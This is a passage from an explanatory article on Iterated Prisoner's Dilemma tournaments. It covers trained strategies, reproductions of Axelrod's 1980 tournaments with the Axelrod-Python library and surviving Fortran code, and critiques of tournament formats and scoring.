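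The signal protects a population because its members score much more than a newcomer does. Suppose 13 members recognise and cooperate with one another, and the newcomer and the residents defect against each other. Ignoring the opening moves, each resident collects 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 points per move, and the newcomer collects 13 × 1 = 13. The newcomer's chance of being the next member copied is therefore 13/494, or 2.6%, instead of the 7% it would have if all 14 scored equally. A lone signaller among 13 cooperators that retaliate has the same disadvantage, so it is harder for signallers to spread in the first place. The first of the two machines ranked second for resistance at this size but only 46th for invasion.

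These signals work like the Southampton team's code words, but the copies are not divided into leaders and helpers. All copies gain equally from cooperating, so a mutant cannot undermine them by refusing to serve a leader, as it can in a team like Southampton's. Knight and colleagues did not test the signals with noise, and expected that they might break down under it.

Zero-determinant strategies did badly except in populations of two, where a strategy never meets its own copy. Extort-2 ranked 152nd of 164 as an invader in populations of 14, largely because two copies that meet can both satisfy its two-to-one rule only by earning exactly 1 point per turn.

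### 45,600 tournaments with random fields

All of these results came from one collection of entrants. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper varied the collection by making 11,400 random draws of between 3 and 195 strategies from 195 in the library. They ran 45,600 tournaments, four for each draw: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both. They also randomly drew the match length (1 to 200 moves), the noise level and the chance of a match ending at random.

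The noise level could be anything from 0 to 1, and noise of 0.9 reverses a program's move nine times in ten. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore based their main results on tournaments in which the noise level and the chance of ending were at most 0.1. This left 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with random endings and 117 with both, so the evidence on these variants comes from far fewer tournaments than the headline total.

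They converted each finishing position to a scale from 0 for first to 1 for last, and ranked strategies by their median position:

| Tournament | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trained hidden Markov model (0.007) | Trained finite state machine (0.010) | Trained lookup table (0.011) |
| Noise | DBS (0.000) | Finite state machine trained with noise (0.008) | Neural network trained with noise (0.013) |
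| Random ending | Trained finite state machine (0.000) | Finite state machine trained with noise (0.013) | MEM2 (0.027) |
| Noise and random ending | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | Prober 3 (0.039) |

A median of 0 means a strategy won at least half of its tournaments. MEM2 switches between Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats and constant defection. Prober 3 tests its opponent with an early defection and keeps defecting if the opponent doesn't respond.

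Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy does well everywhere, apart from a few that generalise better than the rest. One of these exceptions, the finite state machine trained with 5% noise, was in the top four in all four kinds of tournament.

### Five revised properties

Glynatsi and colleagues drew new advice from these tournaments: be nice when there is no noise or matches are long, be provocable in short matches and generous under noise, be a little envious, be clever, and adapt to the environment. Part of their evidence is the correlations between strategies' behaviour and their final positions. In this version of the figures, a positive correlation means the behaviour went with a better position.

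| Behaviour | Standard | Noise | Random ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Cooperating overall | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.06 | −0.60 |
| Cooperating after being exploited | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.61 |
| Resembling a zero-determinant strategy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Using more of the match history | 0.10 | 0.08 | – | – |

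The evidence for being nice is good in standard tournaments but disappears when matches are both noisy and short. It is also indirect, because the analysis measured how often a strategy kept up mutual cooperation, not whether it was ever the first to defect.

The evidence for being generous under noise is mixed. Forgiving an exploiter correlated with a worse finish in every kind of tournament, and the correlation was stronger with noise than without. But winners of noisy tournaments tended to cooperate about half the time after being exploited, which favours forgiving some defections, though not all. Some winners of tournaments with random endings never cooperated after being exploited.

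"Envious" here means willing to take more than the opponent gets. Glynatsi and colleagues measured it by how closely a strategy's play resembled that of a zero-determinant strategy, and the correlations are among the strongest in the table. But a strategy can score high on this measure without exploiting anyone, because Tit for Tat also forces a linear relation between the players' long-run payoffs, by keeping them equal. The behaviour of the trained strategies, which cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones, is better evidence. Zero-determinant strategies themselves were missing from the top ranks, probably because they try to exploit everybody.

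The evidence is clearest for cleverness, since ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments were trained. Complexity alone helps little, as using more of the match history barely correlated with a strategy's rank. Axelrod had likewise found no relation between a program's length and its score. Unlike in 1980, an algorithm can now find the few complicated strategies that work.

The last property, adapting to the environment, is based on the finding that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average strategy in their tournament, except in tournaments with both noise and random endings. Glynatsi and colleagues think this finding may explain Tit for Tat's early success, because copying the opponent brings a program's cooperation rate close to the average. Being close to the average can't be enough by itself, since Tit for Tat no longer wins. A player also can't know the average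 beforehand, so in practice the advice means responding to each opponent.

Many tournaments with randomly drawn strategies provide better evidence than a single tournament. A strategy that keeps finishing near the top of fields of different sizes and membership does not owe its rank to one or two entries that happened to favor it, as Tit for Tat may have in 1980. But the average draw contained 99 of the 195 strategies, so the fields overlapped heavily, and the trained strategies kept meeting opponents they had trained against. The library also contains what its contributors found interesting, including whole families of close relatives, so it is not a representative sample of any population. Seven of the top 15 strategies with random endings were versions of one program, which polls a team of other strategies before each move. Drawing from the library more often cannot correct for how its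 strategies were selected, or show how a strategy would do against people or programs with other aims.

### Strategies from language models

Some recent entrants come from language models. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and ran them in the library. Against 11 standard hand-written programs, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones poorly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the work with four newer models and three styles of prompt. In Moran processes that began with equal numbers of each type, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With 10% noise, they led in 7 and aggressive strategies in 3. Payne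 and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, wrote their own code to run seven Axelrod-style tournaments in which the models chose each move themselves. The models nearly always survived against ten classic strategies. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's cooperated even where this hurt them badly. None of these studies tested the models against the library's trained strategies, which would be much harder opponents.

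## Attempts to reproduce Axelrod's original results

In 2015, when the Axelrod-Python library was new, Vincent Knight emailed Axelrod to ask whether any source code from the tournaments still existed. According to Knight and colleagues, Axelrod replied that he didn't have the code for the first round, but that the code for the second round was online.

Only Axelrod's 1980 report survives from the first tournament, so anyone repeating it has to rebuild the programs from the report's descriptions, which are a few sentences each. The report also includes a table of the scores for every pairing, which *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints. For the second tournament, a University of Michigan web page has the entrants' Fortran code, which can be used in a repeat, but not the final code that ran the tournament.

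### The first tournament, rebuilt from descriptions

In *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on his blog Un peu de math, Knight ran rebuilt versions of all 15 programs in 200-move matches and repeated the tournament 500 times. Tit for Tat came eighth. Bernard Grofman's program, which came fourth in 1980, won with a median score of 2.526 points a move, or about 505 a match. Only the programs originally ranked 9th, 10th and 15th kept their places.

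The same eight nice programs still took the top eight places as in 1980, in a different order and with similar scores. Knight also simulated a population in which high-scoring programs became more common. All eight survived, and the cooperation rate rose towards 100%. The rerun therefore supports Axelrod's finding about niceness, but not Tit for Tat's first place.

Knight suggested several possible causes. The rebuilt programs might differ from the originals, Axelrod might have reported wrong results or run too few repetitions, or the new code might contain errors. The programs certainly differ, because Axelrod's descriptions leave gaps that Axelrod-Python fills with guesses, listed in notes beside the code. Scott Feld's program gradually became less cooperative, but Axelrod did not give the shape of the decline, so the library makes it linear. Jim Graaskamp's program checked whether its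 opponent was Analogy, an entry in a preliminary tournament about which the developers could find nothing. An anonymous entrant's program adjusted its chance of cooperating by a complicated process that Axelrod did not spell out, so the library's version picks a chance at random between 30% and 70%.

Even the winner of the 2019 rerun, Knight's version of Grofman's program, does not match its description. Grofman's rule was to cooperate if both players had made the same choice on the previous move, and otherwise to cooperate with probability 2/7. Knight's version cooperated twice and then played Tit for Tat for five moves before following that rule. The library's developers rewrote the first-tournament programs seven months after the rerun, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of axelrod*.

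An error in Leslie Downing's program would matter most, because results against that program explain much of the difference between the nice programs' scores in 1980. Tit for Tat scored 597 against it, and Rudy Nydegger's program scored 158. Averaged over 15 matches, that difference is 29 points a match, more than Tit for Tat's overall lead of 18 over Nydegger's program. Downing's program also accounts for more than four fifths of Tit for Tat's lead over each of the other nice programs, except Tideman and Chieruzzi's, which did equally well against it. The developers had to guess how Downing's program formed its first estimates of an opponent, and in 2020 they fixed the version that Knight had used.

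The winner also depends on the seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* uses the rewritten programs and, like Axelrod, only five repetitions. With one seed, the program by Stein and Anatol Rapoport wins and Tit for Tat comes fourth. With another, Grofman's program wins and Tit for Tat comes third. With a third, Tit for Tat wins. The same eight programs take the top eight places every time.

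According to Axelrod-Python, Tit for Tat typically does not win, so the third seed is probably unusual. But with that seed, even these imperfect copies produced the winner that Axelrod reported, and Tit for Tat may have done better against the original programs. The reruns are therefore not evidence that his report was wrong. They do suggest that small changes to the other programs, or different random choices, could have kept Tit for Tat from winning the first tournament.

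### The second tournament, with the entrants' code

The 2025 reproduction of the second tournament involved much less guesswork. Knight and colleagues changed the surviving Fortran code only where modern compilers required it, apart from one correction described below. The Axelrod-Python package *axelrod-fortran* lets the library play matches using this code. On each move, the library passes a Fortran function the move number, both scores, both players' previous moves and a random number, and the function returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. However, the surviving code is not exactly what ran in 1980. For example, Axelrod replaced the code for Tit for Tat in 1993.

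Knight and colleagues had every pair of strategies play matches of Axelrod's five lengths, including the missing length of 156 moves, and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Their paper is a preprint, and no journal version or published reply seems to have appeared.

| Program | Rank in 1980 | Rank in rerun | Points a move | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| k42r (Otto Borufsen) | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
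| k44r (William Adams) | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| k49r (Rob Cave) | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| k75r (Paul Harrington) | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |
| k61r (Danny Champion) | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |

Names beginning with k are Fortran function names. Tit for Tat's score is almost exactly what Axelrod reported, which was 434.73 points in an average of 151 moves, or 2.879 a move. Roger Hotz's program again came last. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, mostly by one to three places.

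Axelrod's second tournament corresponds to one of these runs. Tit for Tat was the most likely winner, but with different random choices another program, usually Borufsen's, would have won more than a third of the time.

Borufsen's k42r is a more elaborate Tit for Tat. It normally copies the opponent's last move, but it also has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time. OmegaTitForTat has much the same abilities.

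### What happened to Champion

The largest discrepancy near the top is that Danny Champion's program fell from second to 12th. It cooperates for ten moves, then plays Tit for Tat for 15. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected, the opponent has cooperated on less than 60% of moves, and a random number between 0 and 1 is higher than the opponent's cooperation rate.

To work out that rate, the program counts the opponent's cooperative moves in a variable called ICOOP. Knight and colleagues found that the code never sets ICOOP to zero at the start of a match, so on some computers the count from one match can carry over into the next.

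Suppose Champion has just played 151 moves against a steady cooperator and next meets a program that always defects. On move 30, it divides the roughly 151 cooperations it has counted by 30 and gets a cooperation rate of about 500%. The rate stays above 60% for about 250 moves, longer than four of the five matches, so Champion would never defect after move 25 in those four.

Knight and colleagues added a line that resets the count, and the corrected program came 12th. The bug can explain the fall only if it was active in 1980 and improved Champion's score. If Axelrod's computer ran each match separately, the count always began at zero and the bug had no effect.

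Chance is an unlikely explanation for Champion's drop in the rerun. Its reported score in 1980 works out at 2.873 points a move, well above the 2.791 it scored in the rerun, where it almost never outscored the programs now ranked second and third. A new version of Champion written from Axelrod's description also dropped further than any other leading program. The program that ran in 1980 therefore probably behaved differently from the surviving one, perhaps because of the bug, an older compiler or an unrecorded change.

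### Axelrod's five representative opponents

Axelrod had also found that he could predict a program's overall score from its results against just five opponents. This mattered because he used the five to design the hypothetical tournaments that tested Tit for Tat's robustness. His formula, in points a move, was:

predicted average = 0.795 + 0.202 × (score against S6) + 0.198 × (Revised State Transition) + 0.110 × (Ruler) + 0.072 × (Tester) + 0.086 × (Tranquilizer)

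Axelrod's formula gives a predicted average of about 2.80 for a program that earned 3 points a move against all five opponents. Axelrod reported an R² of 0.979, so the formula accounted for 97.9% of the variation in scores. Knight and colleagues fitted a new formula to their own results with the same five opponents and got an R² of 0.957. Most of the weights changed little; the largest change was in Ruler's, which fell from 0.110 to 0.072. They also tried different numbers of opponents and found little benefit in using more than five.

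The reproduction thus preserved the relationships between the programs much better than some of their individual ranks. But the formula describes only this field, and a program that did well against these five could still do badly against other kinds of opponents.

### How much Tit for Tat's win depends on the field

In the rerun, programs cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and the leading ones cooperated almost perfectly with one another. To find out how much this cooperation helped Tit for Tat, Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from the library that had not been in the tournament. They played all 272 strategies against each other, then used the results to work out who would have won in each of the 78.8 million fields made by adding one, two, three or four of the 209 to the 1980 entrants.

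| Strategies added | Fields | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by k42r | Won by a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

None of the 209 new strategies won when added alone to the 1980 tournament, even though they included the trained strategies that easily beat Tit for Tat in the library's own tournaments. Knight and colleagues conclude that the 1980 field suited Tit for Tat unusually well, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

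They also suggest that adding one strategy made Tit for Tat more likely to win, because its win rate was 85% with the addition and 63% in the original field, but these figures aren't comparable. Tit for Tat won 63% of single runs, each affected by luck. It won 85% of fields (177 of 209) when each winner was apparently decided by scores averaged over 250 repetitions. Averaging removes most of the luck and favours the program with the best average, which was already Tit for Tat in the original field.

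It is more surprising that a single newcomer kept Tit for Tat from winning in 32 of the 209 fields. Its lead over k42r was only 0.017 points a move, averaged over 63 opponents, so one extra opponent against which k42r scores about 1.1 points a move more is enough to put k42r ahead. Knight and colleagues don't explain why Tit for Tat's share of wins falls with two and three newcomers and then rises with four. Even four newcomers make up only 6% of the field, so this experiment can't show what happens when the opposition changes substantially.

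Noise made a much bigger difference. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves in the original field, the average cooperation rate fell to 65% and Tit for Tat dropped to 28th. Mark Batell's program, 47th in 1980, came first, and another that Batell wrote with Robyn Dawes rose from 36th to third. Tit for Tat had still come first in Axelrod's own test with 1% misperception, but that test used the programs from the first tournament. Entrants in both tournaments had no reason to prepare for noise.

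They also added the strategies from the tournament in Stewart and Plotkin's *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), which tested zero-determinant strategies. Most of the entrants were classics such as Tit for Tat, Grim and Random. According to Axelrod-Python, the paper did not fully define the strategies, so the library's versions are partly guesses based on their names.

ZDGTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy, won the 2012 tournament on points. It always cooperates after the opponent cooperates. After the opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated on that move and 1/4 if it had also defected. As a result, its long-run average falls twice as far below 3 points a move as its opponent's. Against constant defection, for example, it averages 0.78 points a move and the defector 1.89. It therefore came only 16th of 19 in matches won.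 Generous Tit for Tat came second on points and Tit for Two Tats third.

When these strategies were added to Axelrod's field, ZDGTFT-2 won again, with 2.834 points a move. Borufsen's k42r came second, Generous Tit for Tat third, and Tit for Tat fourth with 2.812. Cooperation remained high, at 73%, so Tit for Tat can lose first place even when most moves are cooperative.

Finally, Knight and colleagues ranked all 272 strategies together. The lookup table that had won Harper and colleagues' tournament came first with 2.802 points per move, and 11 of the top 15 were trained strategies. The best 1980 entry, k42r, came 16th with 2.735. The table below shows how five of the 1980 entries did in the different fields.

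| Program | 1980 | 1980 field, 1% noise | 2012 strategies added | All 272 | All 272, 1% noise | All 272, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 28 | 4 | 57 | 70 | 69 |
| Champion | 2 | 44 | 8 | 85 | 126 | 156 |
| k42r (Borufsen) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| k80r (Dawes and Batell) | 36 | 3 | 31 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| k65r (Batell) | 47 | 1 | 50 | 28 | 5 | 18 |

This tournament is also a partial test of the trained strategies against unfamiliar opponents, since the library's developers added most of their own versions of the 1980 programs only after the training. The lookup table ranked first both among the library's strategies alone and with the Fortran programs added. But adding those programs moved the hand-written OmegaTitForTat from 12th to third, ahead of eight trained strategies it had trailed. Some of the trained strategies' earlier advantage therefore probably came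 from having trained against the same opponents. The test is only partial because more than three quarters of the field still came from the library.

### Changing the rules instead of the opponents

Rapoport and colleagues had already asked a related question about the first tournament. They left the programs alone and changed the format, the measure of success and the payoffs. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.)

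To test the effect of the format, Rapoport and colleagues used Axelrod's published scores to simulate a two-stage contest. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the winner of each group went on to a final. Across all 756,756 possible allocations, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0% of the time, Stein and Rapoport's 24.8% and Tit for Tat 11.0%. Rapoport and colleagues take this as evidence that Tit for Tat's success depended on the format.

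Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42.1% of the time, but won only about a quarter of its finals. The finalists were usually nice programs, which cooperate with each other almost throughout, so tiny differences in score decided the winner. The two programs that did better than Tit for Tat both defect on the last two moves, which lets them beat it 600 to 595. If the eight nice programs play only one another and themselves, the published scores give Stein and Rapoport's program 4,794 points in total and Tit for Tat 4,790. The two-stage format thus mainly rewards defecting at the end of a match of known length. Axelrod had already removed that opportunity in the second tournament by hiding the length.

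Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won instead of points. Feld's program came first with 12 wins, and Tit for Tat came last with none. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. In 2004 results for 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45. The Southampton helpers probably contributed to this negative correlation, because they tended to win their matches against outsiders while scoring few points.

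Counting wins suits this game badly, although Rapoport and colleagues are right that most sports do it. A program that always defects can never finish a match behind its opponent, so a player who cares only about winning matches has no reason to cooperate and no dilemma. Axelrod had also told entrants to maximise their points. A stronger criticism of scoring by total points is that the total depends on how well other programs do against third parties, as the scores against Downing's program show. Someone choosing how to treat a single partner has no reason to care about those other matches.

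Their point about payoffs is a conjecture, since they did not run a new tournament. They suggest payoffs of 200 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −200 for cooperating against a defector. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but being exploited once can cancel the gains from 200 moves of mutual cooperation. Against an opponent that defects on the last two moves of a 200-move match, Tit for Tat would finish with −3 points and its opponent with 397. Simulations that Kretz published in 2011 support the general idea, because different payoffs produced different winners. Nobody can rerun the first tournament's original programs with new payoffs, but the restored Fortran code would make this possible for the second tournament.
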